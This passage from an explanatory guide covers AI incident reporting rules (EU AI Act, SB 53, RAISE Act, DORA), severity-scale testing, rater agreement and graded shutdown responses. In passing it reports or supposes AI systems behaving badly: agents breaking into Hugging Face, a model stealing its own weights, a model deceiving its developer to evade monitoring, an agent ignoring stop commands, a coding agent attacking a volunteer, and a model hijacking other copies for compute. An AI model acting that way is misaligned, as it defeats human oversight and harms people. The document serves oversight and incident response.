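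The penalties for failing to report are also uncertain. Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain articles, but Article 73 is not among them, so each member state sets its own penalty.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

A separate duty covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the Commission. This duty has applied since August 2025, although models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

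The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories must send a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. These deadlines match Article 73, but the code adds a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or their removal by the model itself. Signatories must report such a breach even if nobody has been harmed.

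Each deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. If a developer reads about a death in January and learns in March that the victim had been using its model, the ten days start in March. This is fair to a developer that sells access to thousands of companies, but it also benefits one that doesn't look for incidents. The code partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to search police and media reports, social media and incident databases.

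The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the response. The root cause analysis can follow later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Near misses have no separate deadline, but the report should include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to a serious incident.

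Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Act covered the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but may not cover future ones. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### California's "critical safety incident"

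California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a **critical safety incident** as any of four events:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
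- the developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

**Catastrophic risk** is a separate and much higher threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition mainly determines what developers must assess and plan for.

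California requires a report of even one injury if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control, not only of disasters with more than 50 victims. Without an injury, even the theft of a complete set of weights is reportable only if it meets another part of the definition. Under the EU code, the same theft must be reported within five days.

Under the section on deadlines, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a model that is about to injure somebody for the first time and has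 not deceived anyone.

SB 53 has a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for "large" frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (Institute for Law & AI, January 2026) listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, though more companies have probably qualified since then with newer models.

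### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought its definitions close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference from California's law is the reporting deadline, which will be 72 hours after a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

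A proposal called the AI Kill Switch Act uses yet another term, "covered incident".

### What financial rules do differently

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers computer incidents of all kinds, and its thresholds are far more precise than those in the AI laws.

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
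| Reach | More than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of normal daily transactions |
| Time | The incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports a critical function is down for more than two |
| Geography | Two or more member states |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |
| Data | A loss that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet legal requirements |
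| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints |

An incident is "major", and so reportable, if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of these criteria. One criterion is enough if it is a malicious intrusion into the firm's systems that may lead to data loss. Under DORA, the firm also adds together two or more incidents within six months that have the same apparent cause, much as in the model scale's 30-day rule.

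The firm must send the first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

Two people who apply DORA to the same facts should usually agree, but they are less likely to agree on what counts as "serious harm to property". The percentage makes the test work for a small bank, and the fixed number means that a very large bank can't ignore an incident that affects 100,000 people because they are only 2% of its clients. DORA's weakness is that almost every criterion measures disruption to a service or its data, and none covers death, injury or discrimination.

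### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | First deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible infrastructure disruption, or a breach of fundamental rights | Yes | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Set by each member state |
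| EU code of practice | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Not for a cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
| SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen or altered weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception | Not for deception | 15 days, plus 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
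| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Not for deception | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| DORA | A critical service affected, plus two criteria or a malicious intrusion | Disruption or an intrusion is enough | 4 hours from classification, at most 24 from awareness | The firm's financial regulator | Set by each member state |

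### One incident under every rule

Suppose a German bank has 800,000 customers in Germany, France and Spain, all of whom use its cards. It buys a loan agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on an American developer's frontier model. After an update, the agent rejects 3,000 applicants, nearly all with foreign surnames. It also overwrites records in the payment system, which it has no reason to touch, and 90,000 customers can't use their cards for 30 hours. One of them can't buy insulin and spends two nights in hospital. Engineers restore the records from a backup. The bank discovers all of this at 9 a.m. on a Monday, tells the vendor at once, and classifies the incident as major at 1 p.m.

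**The bank** must notify its regulator under DORA by 5 p.m. that day. Card payments are a critical service, and the failure affects 11.25% of clients, lasts more than 24 hours and reaches three countries. If the agent had only rejected the applicants, DORA would probably not have required a report, because every computer system was working and no data was lost.

**The vendor** is the provider under the AI Act. If Article 73 applies to the agent, both the hospital stay and the rejections are serious incidents. The Commission's draft gives the example of a credit scorer that excludes people with names from a certain region. For the hospital stay alone, the vendor would have 15 days to report. But discrimination by one operator in three member states at once is probably a widespread infringement, so the vendor has until Wednesday. The payment failure doesn't shorten the deadline, because the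 engineers reversed the failure. In December 2026 the vendor could still argue that Article 111(2) exempts it.

If the bank built the agent for its own use, however, a literal reading of Article 73 would not require it to report. The article covers systems "placed on the Union market", and the Act distinguishes this from putting a system into service for one's own use.

**The developer**, if it has signed the EU code, has 15 days to report after learning of its model's role, which it may not learn until the vendor or the press reports it. The code has no shorter deadline for widespread infringements. In California the incident is probably not reportable, because nobody stole the weights, the model did not deceive its developer, and the harm is far below the catastrophic threshold. It is unclear, though, whether an agent that overwrites records outside its task counts as a "loss of control",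 which SB 53 doesn't define. If it does, and if a diabetic's collapse is a bodily injury, the developer has 15 days to report. The same question would arise under New York's law from January, with a deadline of only 72 hours.

### What internal levels must record

An internal level cannot determine on its own whether an incident is reportable. A thief who steals a frontier model's weights and slightly injures a guard on the way out has caused level 1 bodily harm, but this may be a critical safety incident in California. The incident record therefore needs a separate yes, no or unknown for each law that applies to the operator, and these facts to support the answers:

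- **Five times:** the first signal, when staff learned of the harm, when they first suspected the AI system, when they classified the incident, and when they decided that it met a legal definition. Different laws count from different points, so the safest course is to count from the earliest.
- **Any injury, however small,** along with hospital stays and deaths. In the EU, incidents should go to a lawyer from level 2 of the model scale, because treatment by a doctor can already indicate serious harm.
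- **The people affected in each country,** as a number and as a share of the service's users, and whether the system treated one group worse than others.
- **Hours of downtime, the cost in euros, and whether anyone can restore what was lost.**
- **Unauthorised access to the weights, loss of control, or deception of the developer,** even if no harm followed.
- **Each company's role,** and when it told the others. If a deployer can't reach the provider, for example because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

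Many of these entries will be "unknown" at first. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, and the code lets a developer state which information is missing. Neither allows the developer to delay the report until the investigation is over.

Until a provider has informed the authorities, Article 73(6) bars it from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes and edited log files as possible alterations. The ban concerns investigations, so it shouldn't stop anyone from halting a dangerous system, but a rollback that overwrites the faulty version could destroy evidence. Operators should set up their systems to save the model version, settings and logs automatically, so that responders can stop the system quickly and still comply with the law.

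## Testing a severity scale against past incidents

An operator can test a severity scale before relying on it. Staff rate past incidents using only the written criteria, then compare the levels with how serious the incidents were. They also change one fact about an incident at a time to see when its level changes, and check whether different people assign the same level.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, the full version of their workshop paper on stress-testing. They wanted to know when an AI incident should involve other governments. Operators have a different question to answer, but they can use the same method, and most of the faults it exposed are relevant to their severity scales too.

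### The eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which assessors apply in this order:

1. **Was AI a cause?** If nobody knows yet, the incident stays in while someone finds out.
2. **Is the system in scope?** As written, the framework excludes no field, not even the military.
3. **Has an immediate trigger occurred?** There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer that can't confirm it is able to correct or shut down its system. Any of them means escalation, whether or not anyone has been hurt.
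4. **Is the incident part of a pattern?** If so, assessors treat the related events as one incident and add up the harm.
5. **How severe is the harm?** Level 4 or 5 in any one category of the MIT scale means escalation.
6. **Does the harm cross borders?** Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. Harm that is still spreading can lead to escalation or an alert.
7. **Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?** If so, escalate.
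8. **Was it a serious near miss?** It leads to an alert if it would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

*Escalate* means mobilising an international response. *Alert* means sharing information or offering support. *Discard* means no international action is needed, although the company or its government may still have substantial work to do.

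### The ten incidents

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | 5, severity |
| Users made sexual deepfakes of real people with xAI's Grok | Escalate | 6, borders, after grouping |
| Researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | 8, near miss |
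| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | 6, borders, after grouping |
| A coding agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | 8, hazard |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role | Discard | 1, cause |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | 2, scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | 1, cause |
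| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI | Escalate | 5, severity, after grouping |
| A linked network planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | 5, severity, after grouping |

Gomez and colleagues then varied the facts. If an AI had helped the ricin suspect make the poison, criterion 3 would have escalated the case at once. If thieves had used Moltbook's access tokens to move money, the alert would have become an escalation. A wave of attacks by coding agents on volunteers would have counted as a pattern and would probably have reached level 4 as a group. For the two Russian operations, every variation still led to escalation, so those cases don't show where the boundary lies.

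The walkthrough also exposed a contradiction. The team discarded the military case as out of scope, although Criterion 2 excludes no field and they rated its severity 5. They suggest adding a way to refer such cases elsewhere.

### Why two severe incidents stayed below level 4

Only the deepfake and psychological harm cases scored several 3s but no 4, and under the highest-category rule several 3s never add up to a 4. Gomez and colleagues used the ten-category version of the MIT scale, which had no column for psychological harm and set its numerical thresholds for tangible outcomes such as deaths and financial losses. That version also made no adjustment for children, although the research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the Grok content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities. The current scale addresses both gaps with columns for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation,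 but the test did not cover those columns.

Both incidents were escalated because assessors grouped individual cases. A single deepfake might score 2 or 3 and affect one person in one country. Taken together, the deepfakes were one incident under investigation in twelve jurisdictions, which satisfied criterion 6. The evidence that the psychological harm crossed borders was weaker, because assessors inferred it from the chatbots' worldwide use. An operator that copied the ten-category scale without the rule about borders would have missed both incidents.

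The published results for these cases are inconsistent. The detailed table rates the grouped deepfakes 3 and the grouped psychological harm 4, but the discussion rates the deepfakes 4 to 5. If one team can't rate the deepfakes consistently in a single document, responders using the same scale at night are unlikely to do better.

Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four patterns in how people write escalation rules.

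### Waiting for confirmed harm

A developer may know that somebody has stolen a model's weights, but it usually can't see what the thief does with them. A rule that requires a confirmed injury, as much of EU and Californian law does, makes the developer wait for confirmation it may never get.

The remedy is a **pre-harm trigger**, a condition that forces escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. Such triggers will sometimes cause false alarms, so Gomez and colleagues reserve them for events where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

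The model scale for operators fails this test. Suppose an agent copies a model's weights to an unknown server. Nobody is hurt, and responders may be unable to trace any harm within 24 hours, so the event could get no level. The scale needs a fifth rule that puts certain events at level 4 until someone shows that they are harmless. Reasonable triggers are weights or working credentials leaving the operator's control, an agent that keeps acting after a stop command, and expert-level help with a weapon that could kill many people.

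Near misses need their own criterion because, by definition, they have done little or no harm. Criterion 8 worked well for Moltbook, which had fixed the hole within hours. But an operator should change the part of it where Gomez and colleagues discard a near miss if the failure is specific to one system. That exclusion makes sense for governments but not for the company that runs the system.

They also leave open whether to rate harm that a working control prevented differently from harm avoided by luck. An operator could rate a lucky escape as if the harm had happened. The incident in which the coding agent failed to delete a database only because its password had expired would then get the level for a deleted database. If a permission check had blocked the agent, the operator could record a lower level and confirm that the check still works. Operators will have to collect these cases themselves,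 since no near-miss monitoring system for AI is in wide use, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

### Judging events one at a time

Many small events can add up to a serious one, but only if somebody connects them. Gomez and colleagues group events that share a root cause and happen within a set period:

- **30 days for a technical cause**, such as the same model, dataset or interface
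- **60 days for a shared context**, such as companion chatbots that draw users in the same way
- **90 days for a shared capability**, such as flattery that appears in several companies' models

A single company can reliably check only for technical causes, because the others require data from its competitors. The time limits also caused trouble in the test, because they had expired by the time investigators linked the Russian operations, months or years after some of the events. An operator should therefore be able to reopen a group when new evidence arrives, and should also group events that share an attacker.

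An incident count depends heavily on whether similar cases are grouped into one entry. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 entries for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the 2025 cases presumably come from three entries that summarise many users' experiences. An incident record should therefore state both the number of events and the number of people affected.

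### Thresholds nobody can measure

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. To apply it, a responder would need a list of those duties, a test for whether each one was breached, and a sign of a breach that appears in the company's data. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident and testing them on real cases.

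For discrimination, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers one such substitute. The method compares a group's share of complaints with its share of users, and raises an alarm when the first is more than *β* times the second, where *β* is a chosen threshold. If the group makes at most *b* times as many complaints per harmful event as the average user, its true risk of harm is at least *β*/*b* times the average.

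Suppose families with foreign surnames are 20% of a city's benefit claimants but make 40% of the complaints about its AI agent. Then *β* = 40% / 20% = 2. If they complain at most 1.25 times as readily as others, their risk is at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 times the average. Staff can run the test after every complaint without raising the overall chance of a false alarm above a set limit. Its main weakness is that it can miss a group whose members rarely complain.

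### Treating continuing harm as a single event

OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This is an ongoing problem with no start or end date, and it always affects people in more than one country. A rule written for single events will either keep it escalated permanently, so that escalation no longer signals a change, or never escalate it, even when it gets worse.

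Gomez and colleagues recommend copying how financial regulators treat fraud. Because fraud never stops, a firm measures its normal losses, sets a tolerance, and escalates when losses exceed it. To do the same for AI, companies would need to agree on categories of harm, measure the harm in each category continuously, and then set tolerances.

The alarm should track the rate of harm rather than the raw count, because a growing service will produce more reports even if it becomes no more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and normally produces 20 reports of serious distress. If reports arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would go off at 34 reports and give about one false alarm a year. If traffic doubles, the normal count becomes 40, and the threshold should rise to 59.

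Such an alarm won't detect a rate that was already high at the start, so the operator also needs a fixed ceiling. It can also miss a slow rise if staff keep updating the baseline. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases in Claude conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and an alarm with a baseline recalculated every week would probably have missed the change.

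The reports should come from the operator's own logs and users. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is far too slow for an alarm. They also concluded that statistical models alone could not reliably judge how a risk was developing, and recommended that experts make that judgment using the models. An alarm should therefore alert a person, who assigns the severity level.

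### What ten cases can show

A single missed incident can expose a fault in a scale, but ten incidents are too few to show how often the scale fails. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. They had incomplete evidence for nearly every case because the companies involved held the logs. The test included only three discards, all of them unusual, so it also gives little evidence about false alarms.

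Any test on past incidents is also biased because it includes only those somebody noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues' study of generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automatic monitors caught the rest. An operator that took its test cases only from its own alarms would leave out the kind of incident that people have to report.

### Measuring whether raters agree

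If one trained person rates an incident 2 and another rates it 4, the response will depend on who is on shift. The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters choose the same level, but this treats a one-level gap the same as a three-level gap. It also includes agreement by chance. If two raters each call 90% of cases harmful at random, they will agree 82% of the time. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots as counsellors, a language model and human annotators agreed on whether an answer was harmful in 78% to 87% of cases. After correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.33 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

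**Quadratic weighted kappa** deals with both problems. It squares the gap between two ratings, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one, and compares the average with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Here are two raters' levels for ten invented incidents:

| Incident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
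|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Squared gap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The squared gaps add up to 7, so the average is 0.7. The chance value, 1.9, is the average of the 100 squared gaps between each of A's ten ratings and each of B's ten. Kappa is 1 − 0.7/1.9 ≈ 0.63. If B had given incident 10 a 3, the raters would still have agreed exactly on six incidents out of ten, but kappa would have risen to 0.79. By the usual convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

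Kappa treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 3 to level 4, although the levels only rank incidents by severity. This is acceptable for comparing raters, but an operator should separately count disagreements that would change the response to an incident.

Two raters can also agree well overall but poorly on one part of a classification. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, reports substantial overall agreement between two annotators, but a kappa of only 0.17 for one type of response. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders classified 150 incidents involving children. They agreed acceptably on the type of harm, but only moderately on how the system had failed.

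### How well language models assign severity

Language models can rate far more incidents than people can. In 2025 Mylius spot-checked the classifier behind what became MIT's tracker, and estimated that its severity ratings were one or two levels away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. A few were much further off, in some cases because the original reports were thin or inconsistent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the classifier's ratings match expert consensus about as well as two human experts' ratings match each other.

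For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their weighted kappa for severity was 0.31, which indicates only fair agreement. The score may understate their agreement, because most incidents cause only a few types of harm and are rated 1 for the rest. When nearly all ratings are the same, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

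The reviewers then resolved their disagreements, and MIT compared ratings from eight language models with the agreed ratings. Several models matched or beat 0.31. The comparison favours the models somewhat, since an agreed rating should contain fewer individual mistakes than one person's rating.

The models did worse at assigning the EU AI Act's risk categories. Human reviewers scored 0.56, while four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. Clearer instructions brought Claude Opus 4.6 up to the human level, but MIT developed and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so they may work less well on new ones. The models also varied in how consistently they rated the same incident when asked three times, with Opus 4.6 averaging 94% and Haiku 4.5 averaging 69%.

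These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better. An operator could sensibly use a model as an extra rater that can raise a severity level or flag an incident for a second look, but can't lower a level without a person's approval.

### A test an operator can run in a day

The day before the test, someone who won't be a rater writes one-page summaries of 16 incidents, using only the facts known in the first hour. At least six of the 16 should be serious, because a random sample would contain too few serious incidents. The AI Incident Database's page for the early CSET scale lists 46 incidents as negligible and only six as severe. The rest of the 16 should include near misses, a theft of weights with no known victims, a group of small events, a continuing harm and an event that AI did not cause.

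Two senior people who have not seen the scale then mark each incident they would want to be woken for. Their marks give the operator a standard to compare the scale with, since raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. The organiser sets aside four summaries, keeping at least six serious incidents among the other 12.

1. **9:00 to 11:00.** Three raters separately assign levels to the 12 incidents, at ten minutes each. They write down the criterion that decided each level and anything they couldn't determine.
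2. **11:00 to 12:30.** The group calculates kappa for each pair of raters. It lists every incident that the senior people marked but a rater put below level 4, and every unmarked incident that a rater put at level 4 or 5.
3. **13:30 to 15:00.** The group changes one fact at a time in four incidents. If the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose were too weak to be dangerous, the level should fall. If the same dangerous answer came from a different version of the model, it should stay the same.
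4. **15:00 to 16:00.** The group rewrites the criteria that caused misses, false alarms or disagreements.
5. **16:00 to 17:00.** The raters use the new wording on the four incidents they have not seen.

Catching all six serious incidents in the test is encouraging but weak evidence that the scale works. A scale that misses one serious incident in five would still have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of catching all six. The operator should repeat the exercise with new incidents every few months. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* likewise recommends that developers practise their escalation procedures regularly.

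## Matching each severity level to a response

Operators can match their severity levels to a **graded response**, a series of measures from slowing a system to shutting it down. This lets them handle a minor fault without taking the whole service offline and act on a serious one without first holding a meeting.

### Six measures and what each leaves running

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early and detailed account of such measures, adapted from incident response in cybersecurity. Its 20 measures, which developers can combine, fall into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on capabilities, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. The measures work only for hosted models, because nobody can enforce them on a model whose weights anyone can download.

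The table regroups them into six steps. Rollback, which O'Brien and colleagues treat mainly as a fallback for customers, has its own row.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle (cap requests or tool calls) | Fast or large-scale harm, in proportion to the cap | The fault itself, at a lower rate | Heavy users |
| Disable a capability, such as payments | Harm that needs that capability | Everything else, including other routes to the same harm | Users of that feature |
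| Suspend an account | One customer's misuse | The same person's other accounts, and anyone who copies the method | That customer, and everyone who uses its products |
| Roll back | Faults that the latest change introduced | Older faults | Users of the newer features |
| Suspend the model | New outputs from that model | Other models, and programs that its agents have already launched | All its users |
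| Shut down the model, its agents and their credentials | Everything the operator controls | Copies and effects outside the operator's control | All its users, usually for longer |

The order is only approximate. Suspending one business account can cut off a million people, while a rollback may inconvenience almost nobody.

Throttling works best when the danger comes from speed. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users build agents that can run continuously. Some use them to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. Throttling does much less when harmful answers are scattered among many useful ones, because cutting traffic by 90% removes 90% of both.

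Suspending accounts fails when attackers can get new ones. In another case, attackers break through a developer's filters faster than its staff can repair them. The developer considers keeping its trusted customers connected, but withdraws the model completely because the attackers could hack those customers' accounts.

Only three of the 20 measures in the 2023 list limit what an agent can do (caps on function calls, limits on autonomy and limits on tools), and none revokes its credentials. A guide to kill switches from the trade publication TechTarget partly fills this gap with a "session quarantine", which pauses one task without crashing the rest of the agent, and a hard stop, which cuts the agent's connections and revokes its keys.

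*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) builds these measures into existing security frameworks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose that developers in China commit to emergency measures in advance. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, extends the measures far beyond what a company can do. The responses to his three severity classes range from isolating a single system to shutting down power and other critical infrastructure.

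There is little evidence about which measures work best. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* classified the reported responses to 6,893 incident entries, with a separate category for restrictions on a system. It did not check whether companies carried out the restrictions or whether those restrictions reduced harm.

### Choosing a measure for each level

Responders should act faster and more forcefully as severity rises, but which measure will work depends on the source of the harm. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that blocking an internet address may be enough against a malicious user of a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broad measures at once. Each severity level should therefore set a default measure and a deadline, but leave responders free to choose a better measure.

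Here is an illustration for the model scale, with invented deadlines:

| Level | Default response | Start within | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair in the normal queue, and suspend any abusive account | One working day | Support staff |
| 2 | Throttle, or disable the faulty capability | Four hours | On-call engineer |
| 3 | Disable the capability or roll back, and suspend the model if harm continues after an hour | 30 minutes | On-call engineer |
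| 4 | Suspend the model, unless responders have checked that a narrower measure stops the harm | Ten minutes | Any on-call responder |
| 5 | Shut down the model, its agents and their credentials | At once | Any on-call responder |

The pharmacy chatbot is a level 4 incident, but the exception may apply because switching off only its answers about doses could remove the danger and still let parents check opening hours. Responders have to test this block, and a few successful tests are weak evidence because the model's answers vary. If they send 300 varied questions about doses and the block catches all of them, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such questions (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). This assumes that the test questions resemble the ones parents ask.

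### Assigning a level before the facts are known

In the first minutes after an alarm, responders may not know whether it is real, how many people are affected or whether the AI caused the problem. They should still assign a provisional severity level based on the first evidence.

In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that responders spend the first six hours preserving evidence before they interpret it, since they may only be able to justify saying that something unusual happened. Responders can still assign a provisional severity level during this time, as long as it implies nothing about the cause and only determines what they do until they know more.

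When the known facts fit two levels, responders should choose the higher one. This will cause false alarms, and O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which staff who have seen too many false alarms start to assume the next one is false too. Under the model scale, responders count only harm they can trace from the facts, which limits the problem. Starting with a narrow measure also makes each false alarm less disruptive.

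Reviews should happen at fixed times, for example after 30 minutes, after two hours and then every four hours. Between reviews anyone on call can raise the level, but lowering it should be harder:

- A person who did not set the level has to agree.
- They must record the new fact that justifies the change, such as a pharmacist's finding that the dose was safe. A lack of new complaints is not enough.
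- A successful stop is not a reason to lower the level.

Lifting a containment measure is a separate decision from lowering the severity level. Gruetzemacher argues that responders should remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they return to the situation they started with. A hostile AI system might also have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. Ordinary operators face a milder version of this problem if they restart an agent before revoking the keys it copied.

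In OpenAI's own research, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation.

### Who may stop a system and who may restart it

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a response plan specify who has authority to decide, but leave the division of authority to each developer. In their invented example, about 15% of a model's answers between 1 and 2 a.m. have nothing to do with users' questions, because one copy of the model is hijacking requests to other copies to gain computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most users when 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that there has been a hack, but the chief executive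 and the head of information security are asleep. The team lead checks the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

The plan works because it gave the team lead the authority beforehand, but the response is still slow because only a tenth of the faulty answers reach people who can mark them. If the 3% limit applies to all answers, it will not trigger until 30% of them are faulty.

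Every shift needs at least one person who is awake, has the authority to stop the model and has working access to the controls. These requirements matter more than seniority. If the plan requires a manager's approval, it should also set a time limit, perhaps ten minutes, after which the responder can act without approval.

Toyota gave this kind of power to everyone on its production line, who could pull the "Andon cord" to pause production. Amazon adapted the idea so that customer-support agents could withdraw a defective product from sale. During the Covid-19 vaccine trials, a company or its independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, but restarting it required an investigation and regulators' approval. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

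One person should be able to stop an AI system, but restarting it should require a second person who is responsible for safety and not for revenue. A mistaken stop has a fairly predictable hourly cost and the operator can reverse it, whereas a mistaken restart exposes people to the same danger again. Whoever decides on a restart will also be under pressure from customers and managers who want the service back, and the second person can resist that pressure more easily.

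This arrangement has two risks. The first is that a careless, malicious or deceived employee could take down a service that thousands of people need, so one person acting alone should be able to take only measures that the operator can undo. Deleting a model or its logs should require two people, since it also destroys evidence. The second risk is that a false alarm at 2 a.m. keeps a hospital's system offline until the office opens at nine, so the people who approve restarts must also be on call.

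### When to stop before knowing whether the alarm is real

Suppose a bank's payment agent may be sending money to the wrong accounts. Let

- *p* be the chance that the alarm is real
- *h* be the harm per hour if it is real and the agent keeps running
- *c* be the hourly cost of being stopped
- *d* be the hours needed to find out
- *R* be the cost of a restart

If the bank leaves the agent running while it investigates, the expected harm is *p·h·d*. If it stops the agent at once, it pays *c·d* whether or not the alarm is real. It also pays *R* if the alarm turns out to be false, which has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)·*R*. When the alarm is real, the bank has to stop, repair and restart the agent either way, so those later costs cancel out. Stopping at once is better when

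*p·h·d* > *c·d* + (1 − *p*)·*R*

or, after solving for *p*,

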